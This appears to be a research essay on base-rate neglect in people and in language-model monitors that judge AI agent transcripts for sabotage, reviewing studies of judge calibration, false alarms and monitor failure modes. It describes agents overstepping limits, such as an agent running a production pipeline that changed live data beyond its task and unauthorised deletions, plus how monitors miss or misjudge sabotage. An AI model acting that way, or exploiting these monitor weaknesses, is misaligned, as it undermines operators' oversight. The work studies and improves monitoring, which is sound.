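Ajzen (1977) compared causal and incidental wordings using descriptions of students. In one experiment, people judged whether a student had passed an exam. In the causal version, 75% of the class had passed, or 75% had failed. In the incidental version, a psychologist had interviewed a sample of the class, deliberately chosen so that 75% had passed, or 75% had failed. Changing the base rate moved the average answer by 34 percentage points in the causal version and by 12 in the incidental one. In a second experiment, people judged whether a student would choose history or economics. When the base rate was the share of students who enrolled in each course, the average answer was 65% for a course with 70% of the enrolments and 36% for one with 30%. When the base rate was the make-up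 of a professor's interview sample, the average answers differed by only 2.5 points.

These results are easier to compare as base-rate weights.

| Problem | Incidental base rate | Causal base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cab accident | 0.00 | 0.57 |
| Suicide | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| Passing an exam | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| Choosing a course | 0.06 | 0.70 |

(These are calculations from the published medians and averages. The first two rows measure the weight from an even prior and assume that people took the other figure in the problem at face value. The exam row, and the incidental figure for choosing a course, assume that answers centred on 50%.)

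Part of the gap in Ajzen's experiments may reflect sound reasoning. If the student came from the psychologist's sample, 75% is the right prior, but if the student was just someone who took the course, people were right to ignore the figure, because a sample chosen to include many failures gives no information about the failure rate in the course. The instructions that Tversky and Kahneman quote don't make clear which was the case.

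The size of the effect also varies widely between stories. In one of Bar-Hillel's problems, a pumping station has two nearly identical motors. Motor A has caused 85% of past breakdowns and motor B 15%. After a new breakdown, a test that is right four times out of five points to B. The median estimate of the probability that B was responsible was 40%, almost exactly correct. But across five stories with the same numbers and format, the medians ranged from 38% to 75%, equivalent to a range from full use of the base rate to a weight of about 0.17. Sloman reported in 2005 that he could not reproduce the causal effect with one of Tversky and Kahneman's problems. Causal wording seems to help people overall, but nobody could predict how much it would help with a new sentence about AI transcripts.

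### Why a cause might help

Tversky and Kahneman explain this by saying that people predict events using *causal schemas*, or mental models of what brings an event about. Someone judging whether a student passed an exam thinks about the student's ability and the difficulty of the exam. The pass rate is useful because it shows how difficult the exam was. The make-up of an interviewer's sample doesn't describe anything that affects the result, so it isn't part of the schema. *Implicit assumptions in the Tversky/Kahneman example of the blue and green taxicabs* quotes a later passage in which Kahneman describes a mind "hungry for causal stories" that cannot use the number of cabs.

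The effect extends to fairly low base rates. Tversky and Kahneman gave people a school counsellor's description of a student called David and asked how likely he was to have won a scholarship. The median answer was 25% when 5% of the students at his school had won one, and 50% when 40% had. These answers give a base-rate weight of 0.43. The low rate presumably made the scholarship seem hard to get.

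Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people accept a base rate that fills a gap in their schema but resist one that would force them to revise that schema, even if the base rate has a causal reading. Nisbett and Borgida (1975) told people about an experiment in which a man seemed to have a seizure while talking to other participants over an intercom. None of the fifteen people tested came out when he first asked for help, and six never came out at all. Nisbett and Borgida then showed films of three participants and asked what each had done. People who knew the results made the same predictions as people who didn't, and both groups tended to guess that the friendly-looking men had tried to help.

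Bar-Hillel's more general explanation is that people rank information by how relevant it seems, let the more relevant information dominate, and combine information only when it seems equally relevant. A causal statement seems more relevant than a bare count, and information about the particular case seems more relevant than information about a population. Making the evidence less specific should therefore lead people to use the base rate again, even without causal wording.

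Bar-Hillel tested this with another cab problem. The victim didn't see the cab's colour but heard an intercom, which 80% of the smaller company's cabs and 20% of the larger company's cabs have. The likelihood ratio is still 4, and the base rate is still just a count of cabs. The median answer was 48%, which implies a weight of about 0.85 on the base rate. Causal schemas alone don't easily explain this result.

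In a version with two witnesses, one who is right 80% of the time says the cab belonged to the smaller company, and one who is right 70% of the time says it belonged to the larger. Fourteen of 27 people answered 55%, halfway between the 80% and the 30% that the two statements suggest separately. They could combine two uncertain sources but still left out the number of cabs. (The correct answer is 23%, as in the similar puzzle that Li and Rui gave to language models.)

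This explanation is weak because Bar-Hillel has no theory of what makes information seem relevant and never asked participants to rate its relevance. Lyon and Slovic (1976) came closer to a direct test by asking people to choose among written arguments that the base rate, the witness or both were relevant. Half chose the argument for the witness alone, even though the correct argument was one of the options.

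A third explanation, from Krynski and Tenenbaum (2007), concerns the false-positive rate. In one version of a well-known breast cancer screening problem, 80% of women with cancer test positive, and so do 15% of women without it, for no stated reason. In a causal version, 30% of women have a harmless cyst and half of those test positive, which again makes 15%. *Causal structure and statistical reasoning* reports that people can overcome base-rate neglect when they know what causes the false positives.

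On this account, people build a causal model of how the evidence arose and put the numbers into it. They leave out or misread any number that has no place in the model. Once the model includes cysts, a positive test has two possible causes, and people naturally ask which is more common. The base rate of cancer helps answer that question, even though its wording has not changed. The equivalent for a monitor would be a prompt that explains why false alarms happen as well as how often. For example, the prompt could mention that honest agents often delete temporary files at the end of a task.

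The cause of a false alarm also determines how much a second alarm should raise the probability of misbehaviour. *The role of causal models in multiple judgments under uncertainty* (Hayes, Hawkins and colleagues, 2014) found that people's estimates were more stable over several observations when the false positives had a stated cause, and that people treated unexplained false positives as random. Suppose 1 transcript in 1,000 is bad, and a monitor with a likelihood ratio of 90 flags the same transcript twice. If the monitor's errors are random, the two flags raise the probability of misbehaviour to 89%. If something in the transcript triggers the monitor every time, the second flag adds no information and the probability stays at 8%.

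### Natural frequencies

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) instead changed the format of the numbers to *natural frequencies*, which are counts from one population, sorted first by who has the condition and then by who tests positive.

Casscells and colleagues (1978) gave 60 students and doctors at Harvard Medical School a question that shows the difference. A disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and the test for it has a false-positive rate of 5%. What is the chance that someone who tests positive has the disease? Almost half answered 95%, and only 11 gave the right answer of 2% (assuming the test catches every case). In natural frequencies, out of 1,000 people, 1 has the disease and tests positive, and about 50 healthy people also test positive, so the answer is about 1 in 51. The counts already include the base rate, so the reader can't forget it.

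Huang and colleagues cite Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's work as evidence that this format reduces base-rate neglect in people. Psychologists disagree about why. Some think human minds evolved to learn from counts of events and handle percentages poorly. Others think natural frequencies help because they make it clear which groups are part of which and do some of the calculation in advance, so any format that did the same would help. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), a study of how people rely on AI advice, points out that the reader still has some work to do.

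Natural frequencies help because they show true and false alarms as counts from the same population, like the 900 and 9,990 flags among a million transcripts in the earlier example. Rewriting 0.5% as "1 in 200" doesn't make it a natural frequency. People who review flags could be told that about 80 of the last 1,000 were real. A judge reading a single transcript is harder to help this way, because nobody has counted how many harmless transcripts contain the same evidence.

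There is little evidence on whether natural frequencies help language models. Huang and colleagues state that they do, but cite another study and report no measurement of their own. *Do Chains-of-Thoughts of Large Language Models Suffer from Hallucinations, Cognitive Biases* (2025) reports a trial on one problem, in which Gemini and ChatGPT were told to use natural frequencies. Gemini rephrased one percentage, then reached the right conclusion by a faulty argument. ChatGPT first solved the problem correctly with Bayes' rule and ordinary percentages, then solved it again using 1,000 imaginary cases. Neither result shows that natural frequencies helped. Both models also had to convert the numbers themselves, whereas natural frequencies help people mainly because someone else has already done the conversion.

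According to Tversky and Kahneman, people also give a base rate more weight when they judge many cases that share it, or when they see it change from one problem to the next. A monitor that starts a new conversation for each transcript meets neither condition.

### Language models and causal statements

No published experiment appears to compare causal and incidental base rates in language models. The ordinary cab problem would be a poor place to start, because models already give the correct answer of 41% and causal wording couldn't improve it. *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022) found that even GPT-3 gave roughly the correct answer, though it may have seen the problem in training. The stronger models of 2024 were nearly always right on the attacker puzzle.

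A better test would use a problem where models do neglect the base rate, such as Li and Rui's descriptions of Jason. In one version, the pool could contain 75 computer scientists and 25 humanities professors. In another, universities could hire three computer scientists for every humanities professor because of student demand. Each version would be worth running with both "indicate" and "compute", since a model that works through Bayes' rule should give the same answer to both versions.

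The closest existing experiments test how models reason about a *collider*, a structure in which two independent causes can produce the same effect, just as cancer and a cyst can both produce a positive test. They mainly test for *explaining away*. Learning that a woman who tested positive has a cyst makes cancer less likely, because the cyst already accounts for the result.

Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, gave four models the same eleven questions that 48 students had answered in an earlier study. In one story, high urbanisation and low interest in religion each cause high social mobility. The models were told, for example, that a society has high mobility and high urbanisation, and judged how likely it was to have low interest in religion. The presence of one cause should make the other less likely, an effect called explaining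 away. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus showed this effect more strongly than the students, while GPT-3.5 and Gemini-Pro wrongly judged the other cause to be more likely.

*Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026), a follow-up with more than twenty models, found that most explained away much more strongly than people do. Irrelevant text in the prompt weakened this in many models, and step-by-step reasoning largely restored it. So most models can use a causal statement in a prompt, which is necessary for causal wording to help.

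But neither study shows how models use a base rate, because the problems don't contain one. Without it, the answers can be checked only for whether they move in the correct direction, not against a correct probability. The 2025 study estimated the priors that would best explain the answers. In its simplest model these were 53% for people and between 42% and 63% for the language models, as if each cause was about as likely to be present as absent. That assumption is reasonable for high urbanisation but would be badly wrong for sabotage. A language model would presumably assign sabotage a lower prior, so these estimates are weak evidence about what a monitor does when its prompt gives no base rate.

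Dettki and colleagues' 2026 results also suggest a possible problem with causal prompts. Most of the models treated the stated causes as almost the only ones, while people allowed more for unmentioned causes. If a monitor did the same, a prompt that named one sinister cause of a suspicious action could lead it to underestimate the probability of innocent ones.

Other work rewords a probability without adding a cause. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, asked seven models for advice on 240 decisions about health, money, careers and legal matters. One prompt might give an 80% chance of success, and another, for the same decision, a 20% chance of not succeeding. The models could recommend the action, advise against it or say they were uncertain. Their recommendation changed in 32.4% of cases, nearly always to or from "uncertain". It switched between for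 and against the action in 0.6% of cases.

Zhang and colleagues then tried to remove the effect, using three of the models and 32 of the decisions. With conversational wording, recommendations changed 34.2% of the time. When the prompt stated both probabilities, the rate fell to 6.7%, about the same as when the models were given an identical prompt twice. Telling the models to work out the other probability themselves reduced the rate only to 22.8%.

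This is good evidence that equivalent probabilities can lead to different advice, but it doesn't test base-rate neglect. The prompt gives the probability of the outcome directly, so the model has no separate evidence to combine with it. A model could also give the same bad advice under both wordings. And the lowest probability in the experiment was 20%, far above the rate of most misbehaviour that monitors look for. Still, it would take little effort to state in a monitor's prompt both the share of cases that involve misbehaviour and the share that don't, and see whether its judgments improve.

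### Telling a monitor that sabotage is rare

An operator could state the same rate of sabotage as a count or with a cause:

- "1 in 200 transcripts in this batch contains sabotage."
- "A flaw in training makes this model sabotage 1 task in 200."

If both statements of the base rate describe the same population, Bayes' rule treats them identically, because it uses only the number and not what produced it. In either case the prior odds are 1 to 199, and evidence with a likelihood ratio of 90 raises the probability of sabotage to 31%. The populations match only if every transcript in the batch covers one task by this model, the tasks are typical of its work, and nobody selected the transcripts because they looked suspicious.

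Otherwise the statements can justify different conclusions. Suppose the batch has 200 transcripts. According to the first statement, exactly one contains sabotage, so once a reviewer finds it, the other 199 are clean. According to the second, one is only the expected number. If the tasks are independent, there is a 37% chance that the batch contains no sabotage, and finding one case doesn't make the other transcripts less likely to contain it. The second statement also applies to the model's next batch of similar work, while the first may not.

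Filtering can make the share of transcripts that contain sabotage differ further from the rate at which a flaw causes it. If a flaw causes sabotage in 1 task in 200, and an earlier monitor with a likelihood ratio of 90 selected the transcripts, 31% of the selected transcripts would contain sabotage. A second monitor that used 1 in 200 as its prior for that batch, without counting the first flag as evidence, would greatly underestimate the chance of sabotage. The rate can also vary by type of task. If 5% of all tasks involve safety tests, and the flaw appears in 10% of those and nowhere else, the overall rate is still 1 in 200, but the right prior is 10% for a transcript that involves safety tests and zero for any other.

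Even if language models respond to causes as people do, the second statement might make a monitor's judgments worse. In the cab problem, the causal wording gives people a reason to expect the common outcome, because reckless Green drivers make a Green cab more likely. The second statement mentions a training flaw, which is a reason to expect the rare outcome, sabotage. A monitor might conclude that the model is a saboteur and pay little attention to "1 task in 200". A statement closer to the cab problem would give a cause of good behaviour, such as "This model's training leads it to complete 199 tasks in 200 honestly."

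A higher or lower answer under one wording wouldn't show which wording helps a monitor use the base rate. A tester would need to change the rate within each wording, for example from 1 in 200 to 1 in 20, which should multiply the odds in the monitor's answer by about 10.5. If the flaw wording raised the monitor's log odds of sabotage by the same amount at both rates, it wouldn't have made the monitor's answers any more sensitive to the base rate.

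## Experiments on how safety judges respond to context and resemblance

No published study appears to have changed the rate of misbehaviour stated in a monitor's prompt while keeping the transcripts the same. When researchers account for the rarity of misbehaviour, they usually do so in the scoring. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can predict that an AI system is about to act unethically, warns of the base-rate fallacy and calculates precision as if 8% of cases were bad. This accounts for the base rate in measuring a model's performance but doesn't test whether the model considers it when judging cases.

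The evidence on judges doing their actual work is therefore indirect. The closest experiments vary the mix of good and bad cases in the judge's prompt.

### Changing the cases around the one being judged

Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, asked three small open models to find toxic, offensive or hateful sentences in online comments. In one condition, the model read a single sentence, answered yes or no, and was told to say no if unsure. All three models flagged too many sentences. About 11% of the sentences in the toxicity data are toxic, but Llama 3 8B flagged 37%. It caught 98% of the toxic sentences and also flagged about 30% of the harmless ones. A model that sees one sentence and no base rate can't know that toxicity is rare in the collection, so it wasn't ignoring a base rate it had been given.

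In another condition, the model read a numbered list of sentences, of which 5%, 10%, 25% or 50% were harmful, and returned the numbers of the harmful ones. The share that Llama 3 flagged was now much closer to the true share. Ghorbanpour and Fraser suggest that a list gives the model a better prior for how many sentences are harmful, though not for which ones.

A match between the flagged share and the true share is weak evidence that a judge uses the base rate, because the flagged share rises with the true share even if the judge never adjusts. A judge that always catches 98% of harmful sentences and flags 30% of harmless ones will flag 33% of a list when 5% of it is harmful and 64% when half of it is. Llama 3 also caught a smaller fraction of the harmful sentences when they were rarer. This is stronger evidence, since a judge that uses the base rate should require more proof before flagging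 a rarer event. But a monitor that reads one transcript per conversation has no list from which to estimate the base rate.

Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, changed the worked examples in a judge's prompt instead. The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, decided whether answers to questions about videos matched the correct answers. Its prompt contained four examples with verdicts, of which one, two or three were "Yes" (meaning the answer was acceptable).

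| "Yes" verdicts among the four examples | Answers accepted, NExT-QA | Answers accepted, MSVD-QA |
|---|---|---|
| One | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| Two (two sets of examples) | 55.5%, 55.0% | 61.5%, 66.0% |
| Three | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| Human consensus | 56.5% | 63.5% |

Only the examples with three "Yes" answers in four clearly changed the judge's acceptance rate, which rose. If the judge had treated the examples as a sample of the population, those with one "Yes" in four should have lowered the rate by about as much. Ahmad and colleagues think the judge was already biased towards "Yes", so the examples with one "Yes" only cancelled that bias. The size of the effect is uncertain because it comes from a single set of examples, which also had a different mix of question types. There was no indication in the prompt that the examples were drawn at random, so they were not a good reason to change the acceptance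 rate at all. Adjusting the examples is evidently a poor substitute for stating a base rate.

### Judges that keep to their own idea of "unsafe"

A stated base rate can help only if judges act on what their prompts tell them. Alloula, Licini and colleagues tested this in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) with ten general-purpose models and three specialist safety classifiers. Each judge read a safety policy and a user's request, then answered "safe" or "unsafe". The policy listed five categories of harmful content and said how severe a request must be to count as unsafe. For example, a neutral remark about the history of discrimination against women falls under violence and hate but is mild enough to count as safe.

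The study measures two properties:

- *Context-sensitivity* is the share of requests on which a judge changes its verdict when the prompt adds information about the request and the policy stays the same.
- *Steerability* is the share of requests on which a judge changes its verdict when the policy changes and the request stays the same.

Judges can also change their verdicts for the worse, so Alloula and colleagues compared the verdicts with labels from human annotators as well.

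One test of judges' sensitivity to context used 194 English requests containing slang or events from after July 2024, close to the end of the judges' training data. Adding an explanation of the unfamiliar term raised the average F1 score by 0.06. (F1 combines precision and the true-positive rate into one number between 0 and 1.) GPT-OSS gained 0.09, while Qwen3 did slightly worse with explanations than without. On 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, explanations brought no consistent benefit, probably because most judges already knew the terms. In both collections, judges changed their verdicts more often when the words in a request were rare in a large sample of web text. Giving judges explanations taken from other requests did little harm.

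The judges responded much less to policies. Removing the policy made almost no difference to their accuracy, so they must have learned something very like it in training. Alloula and colleagues then tried two new policies. One counted any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. The other counted any mention of a listed category as unsafe, even a question about where to find resources on self-harm. Following these policies would have required the judges to change more than 15% of their verdicts on the multilingual requests. They changed about 5%, and their accuracy fell by up to 0.15.

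Misunderstanding alone does not explain the judges' errors. Most of them perfectly applied a policy that said only ball sports were unsafe, although a few, including the Claude models, misjudged 15% to 45% of requests that were harmful in the ordinary sense but unrelated to sport. When the prompt kept the new definitions but removed every mention of safety, asking only for "1" or "2", steerability more than doubled, though it still fell short of what the policies required.

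Alloula and colleagues describe this in Bayesian terms. A judge has a prior from training about which content is unsafe, and if that prior is strong, the stated policy barely changes the judgment. This is related to base-rate neglect, since in both cases a sentence in the prompt should change the answer and doesn't. But someone who neglects a base rate gives a prior too little weight, whereas these judges give theirs too much. The two errors would be the same if a judge also had a fixed estimate from training of how common misbehaviour is and kept to it when the prompt gave a different figure, but nobody has shown that judges do this.

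Also, a policy defines what counts as unsafe, while a base rate is how often unsafe things occur. A judge might refuse to call a question about wine unsafe, even if its policy prohibits discussing alcohol, and still correctly use a base rate of 1 in 1,000 when it is unsure what an agent did.

Counting changed verdicts would not reveal base-rate neglect. If the stated base rate falls from 50% to 5%, Bayes' rule divides the odds by 19. A judge that flags every transcript it rates above 50% should then withdraw only the flags on transcripts it had rated between 50% and 95%, so an ideal judge might change no verdicts on a set of clear-cut transcripts.

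The rigidity fits the idea that judges go by resemblance, since a question about self-harm resources doesn't look like a typical unsafe request, whatever the policy says. Another possible explanation, which Alloula and colleagues raise for the specialist judges, is that developers may deliberately train them to resist instructions that redefine safety. That seems less likely to explain a similar result from outside safety. In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues told judges to score only the rhetoric of an argument, but the judges scored a bare assertion that matched their training higher than a well-made argument against it.

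### Context that does change verdicts

Judges do respond to context. *Context Over Content* reports 18,240 judgments in which three judges scored the same responses under prompts that differed by one sentence. The judges were more lenient when that sentence said that low scores would lead to the judged model being retrained. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), judges preferred answers dated 2025 to answers dated 1950, but none of their written justifications mentioned the date. A judge's explanation is therefore poor evidence of whether it used a base rate.

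*Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Shahriar and colleagues added details to code under security review, such as who wrote it or what an earlier automated check had concluded. The details mainly changed how readily eight models flagged the code, and had less effect on how well they told flawed code from sound code. This is encouraging because a stated base rate should have the same effect, since it adds the same amount to the log odds of every case. Prompts can evidently make models more or less willing to flag, but whether models would adjust by the right amount is a separate question.

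Judges may also switch between two sources of information instead of combining them. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), four judges checked whether documents were up to date, using the texts and a separate, incomplete record. They missed many faults that the record didn't cover. When the prompt warned that the record was incomplete or less reliable, three of the judges again caught most of these faults, but their false alarms also returned to about their level with the texts alone. These three seem to have gone back to relying on the texts instead of weighing them against the record for each document. The experiment had only 24 pairs of documents per condition, but GPT-4o did much the same when judging whether Jason was a computer scientist, using either the base rate or the description and never both.

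### Scores that leave out the base rate

Many monitors don't output probabilities. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) compares how 16 judge models scored 2,904 transcripts of coding agents for severity, from 1 (no issue) to 10 (catastrophic and irreversible harm). Apollo, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, made the transcripts by having a language model insert failures, such as a password written to a log or a deletion the user hadn't authorised, into real coding sessions. Apollo told each judge which of five types of failure to look for, but not what the specific failure was or how severe it was meant to be.

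Some models were consistently more severe than others, with Gemini 2.5 Flash tending to give high scores and the Claude models low ones. In one transcript, an agent asked to fix a bug and write tests also ran a full production pipeline, which made hard-to-reverse changes to live data. The reference score was 8. GPT-5.5 gave it 7, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised the violation but gave it 2 because the fix was correct and the pipeline had finished without errors. Of these two judges, only GPT-5.5 would bring the transcript to the attention of operators who review everything that scores 7 or more. In another transcript, an agent saved a website token that is public by design. The reference score was 2, and the judges' scores ranged from 1 to 8.

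*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) found similar differences on a task with definite answers. Ten recent models judged whether 600 answers to very hard exam questions were correct, with the right answer in the prompt. Their accuracy averaged 96.5% and hardly depended on how the researchers set up the judge. But the share of a judge's errors that came from accepting wrong answers, rather than rejecting right ones, differed by up to 56 percentage points between models, so two judges with the same accuracy can make mostly opposite mistakes. A more detailed prompt lowered that share by 29 points.

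Apollo Research uses "calibration" to mean agreement with the reference scores, which is different from the calibration of probabilities. Severity scores measure how bad something is, not how likely it is to have happened. A leaked password is equally serious whether 1 agent in 10 leaks passwords or 1 in 10,000, so a judge that gives it the same score in both cases isn't neglecting the base rate.

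The base rate also matters when the judge can't tell what happened. Suppose a deleted log deserves a 9 if the agent was covering its tracks and a 1 if it was tidying up. A judge that averages over the two possibilities should give a 5 if they are equally likely, but only about 1.6 if the probability of a cover-up is 8%. A judge that scores how bad the deletion looks will give a 9 in both cases. Unless the rubric specifies how to handle this uncertainty, operators can't know which kind of score they are getting. If they then use a threshold to turn scores into flags, the precision of those flags depends on the base rate, which the system doesn't account for.

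The reference scores in this study also came from language models. Several models, told what failure each transcript contained, scored it and corrected the scores in stages. Apollo Research adjusted this process until its scores agreed with those of Apollo's researchers in 99 of the 100 cases they checked by hand. A judge therefore does well by agreeing with other models, which makes the ranking of judges somewhat uncertain. The disagreements between judges don't depend on the reference scores, since a 2 and a 7 for the same transcript are far apart in any case.

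Some judges from the same company also made similar errors. Their errors, measured as differences from the reference scores, had correlations of up to 0.78 among the Claude models and 0.76 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Mistakes in the reference scores would make all the judges' errors look correlated, but they wouldn't easily explain why the Gemini models showed no comparable pattern. Two flags from closely related judges are therefore much weaker evidence than two independent flags. Apollo Research recommends combining models from different companies, which worked better in its tests than running one model several times. Using different companies' models may not be enough, since *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that judges from different families still made correlated errors when they shared a prompt.

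Some monitors are supposed to treat their scores as probabilities, but their instructions can themselves imply a base rate. *Stress Testing Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Against Covert Misalignment* (2026) uses a prompt in the style of SHADE-Arena, a benchmark in which agents pursue harmful hidden tasks. The prompt calls for a suspicion score from 0 to 100, suggests treating it as the probability that the agent behaved inappropriately, and defines 50 as having "no idea". A monitor with no evidence either way should instead give the base rate, which is 0.1 on this scale if 1 transcript in 1,000 is bad. Answering 50 repeats the mistake of Kahneman and Tversky's volunteers, who gave even chances that Dick was an engineer. The prompt also instructs the monitor to use the whole scale, although at that base rate an accurate monitor would score nearly every transcript below 1. These instructions do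 no harm on a test set in which half the transcripts are bad.

### Resemblance and false alarms

A judge that relies on resemblance flags a transcript because it looks like misbehaviour. When this causes a false alarm, the judge may have made either of two errors. It may have overestimated the strength of the evidence. Deleting files looks like sabotage, for example, but honest agents routinely delete files, so the true likelihood ratio is low. Or it may have judged the evidence correctly and then neglected the base rate. The studies of resemblance in monitors never vary the base rate, so they can show that resemblance affects a monitor's verdicts but not which of these errors the monitor makes.

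Detectors can be more likely to flag a harmless run when it resembles an attack. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector that flags 12% of ordinary harmless runs but 39% of "hard negatives", which are harmless runs that look like attacks. Going by the published figures, it catches about 77% of attacks, so its flags have a likelihood ratio of about 6.5 against ordinary runs but only 2 against hard negatives. The study also covers simple classifiers that use word counts, so the problem isn't limited to language models.

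In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) used transcripts in which an agent reads a user's emails, works out how much she owes her friends and pays them. In the harmful transcripts, the agent breaks one of the rules for these payments. Each has a harmless version that differs only in the violation. The researchers lengthened the transcripts with irrelevant searches through emails and files, then had seven Claude models score each one for suspicion from 1 to 5. Above 30,000 tokens (words or parts of words), harmless transcripts could receive higher average scores than harmful ones. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap between the two averages had almost vanished at 50,000 tokens.

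Resemblance is a plausible cause. The prompt said that it is never suspicious for the agent to read information available to it, even sensitive information. The added material consisted of such reading, but the monitors apparently treated it as suspicious anyway. Yang and colleagues blame overload instead, and suggest that a monitor defaults to judging behavior suspicious when it loses track of a long transcript. As evidence, they report that the gap rose above 1.5 points for most types of violation when one model extracted the relevant facts in neutral language and another judged only those facts. But this remedy would work under either explanation, because a short list of facts is easier to follow and also leaves out most of what merely looks suspicious.

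The result isn't base-rate neglect under either explanation. A monitor might reasonably start with a higher prior for a long transcript, because it gives an agent more opportunities to misbehave, but the twins are about equally long and should get the same prior. If their scores are also the same, the scores contain no evidence, and even perfect use of the base rate can't make them useful. Arike, Moreno and colleagues likewise found in *How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?* that monitors often do better with less information.

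A broader benchmark, *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), gives some support to the resemblance account. It tested 22 models on 1,505 pairs of responses, each with one harmless response and one that shows misbehaviour. Models that missed fewer bad responses tended to raise more false alarms (a correlation of −0.54), but this may only mean that the models had different thresholds for flagging a response.

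When the prompt required monitors to quote evidence for each flag, they missed fewer violations of safety rules and permissions, but their false alarms in this category rose sharply. The researchers think this requirement leads monitors to read too much into text that is easy to quote. Requiring quotes helped little with sycophancy, where a model is swayed by cues such as a user's opinion and the fault may not lie in any one passage.

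Training had a similarly narrow effect. Yang and colleagues trained a small model to recognise insecure code, and its miss rate on such code fell from 59% to zero, with a false-alarm rate of 3%. The same model then missed 86% of coding cases in which the AI had exploited a loophole in its task. It had apparently learned what one kind of misbehaviour looks like. However, exactly half the responses in this benchmark are bad, so a monitor that assumes even odds has the right prior for it.

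A model's estimate of how common something is can also influence its verdict when it shouldn't. In *On Fact and Frequency*, van de Sande, Acar and colleagues (2025) took false claims about the climate that three models had labeled false and reworded them to sound uncertain, for example by adding "It is believed that". The models no longer labeled about a quarter of the reworded claims false. In a separate prompt, the models estimated how often people make statements of that type, on a scale from 1 to 100. Each additional ten points roughly doubled the odds that GPT-4o would change its verdict, and raised them by 28% for Llama 3 and 61% for DeepSeek-V2.

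The models appear to be substituting familiarity for probability rather than using a base rate, since how often people say something is not how often it is true. The evidence is weak, because the estimates explained little of the variation for two of the three models. The wording may also explain the result. A sentence beginning "It is believed that" is a common kind of statement and may be literally true even when the belief is false, and rewordings of this type changed about half the verdicts.

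Several of these experiments used models that are now old, but newer judges still respond to irrelevant features. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), twelve kinds of irrelevant cue changed an average of 9.7 verdicts per 100 beyond chance for the median 2026 judge, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would give a judge the same transcripts several times, with the rate of sabotage stated as 50%, 5% or 0.1%. Each rate would appear once as a count ("5% of the transcripts in this batch contain sabotage") and once with a cause ("A flaw in training makes this model sabotage 5% of its tasks"). The judge would give a probability, to several decimal places, instead of a verdict or a suspicion score. The table shows how much each answer should change under Bayes' rule.

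| Judge's answer at a stated rate of 50% | Required answer at 5% | Required answer at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 32% | 0.9% |
| 99% | 84% | 9% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 50% |

A judge that answered 90%, 85% and 80% at base rates of 50%, 5% and 0.1% would have a base-rate weight of 0.16 between 50% and 5%, and 0.12 between 50% and 0.1%.

The stated rates should be true if possible, since a judge that recognises a test may have reason to disregard them. A tester could make the counts true by placing the same 10 bad and 10 harmless transcripts in three batches, then adding other harmless transcripts until the batches contained 20, 200 and 10,000. The judge would read every transcript in every batch, each in a separate conversation, and the tester would compare its answers on the 20 shared transcripts. The causal statements would be true only of a model trained to commit sabotage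 at the stated rates, so a tester might have to invent them.

Before seeing a transcript, the judge should also estimate the probability that a random one from the batch contains sabotage, to check that it interprets the stated rate correctly. A version of the prompt that gives no rate would show what rate the judge uses by default. If its answers matched its answers at a stated rate of 50%, it would be treating sabotage as equally likely as not.

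The shared transcripts should include some that look innocent and some harmless ones that look like sabotage. If the judge used the given base rate fully for the innocent-looking transcripts and hardly at all for the others, as GPT-4o did with the bland and stereotyped descriptions of Jason, it would probably be judging by resemblance. Giving the rate little weight for every transcript would suggest that the judge relies on its own base rate. Repeating the test with "class 1" in place of "sabotage" would show whether the word makes the judge rigid, as "unsafe" did for the judges that Alloula and colleagues tested.

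## Monitor test scores recalculated for rare misbehaviour

Instead of running such an experiment, researchers usually measure a monitor's true-positive and false-positive rates on a test set with many bad cases, then use Bayes' rule to calculate its precision at a lower, more realistic base rate.

A test with 500 bad and 500 harmless transcripts is enough for a reasonable estimate of both rates. But the calculation assumes *prior shift*, which means that only the base rate differs between the test and real use, while the bad cases and the harmless cases each stay the same.

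### The argument from intrusion detection

The method comes from computer security. Axelsson applied it in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) to programs that search computer logs for signs of a break-in. He imagined a site with a couple of dozen users, whose machines write 1,000,000 log records a day. If there are two intrusions a day and each affects 10 records, the base rate is 2 in 100,000.

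Suppose a detector catches every intrusion and has a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000. Its precision is then about 67%. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, its precision is still 58%. But if the false-positive rate rises to 1 in 1,000, precision falls to 2%, even if the detector catches every intrusion. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit a detector's usefulness much more than missed attacks do.

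The argument also depends on how people react to false alarms. Axelsson grouped the records into 100,000 events a day, so a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 produces about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones. A security officer could check every alarm, but Axelsson thought the officer would soon learn to ignore them. He had no experiments on security staff to support this and relied on studies of power stations, paper mills and similar plants, which suggested that operators stop trusting an alarm well before half its warnings are false.

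Axelsson then compared his requirement with published tests. The detectors that looked for unusual behaviour had false-positive rates at least ten times too high. A few other detectors came close to the requirement, but one of these results came from simulated network traffic. Axelsson warned that the false-positive rate in that test would hold in real use only if the simulated traffic was realistic.

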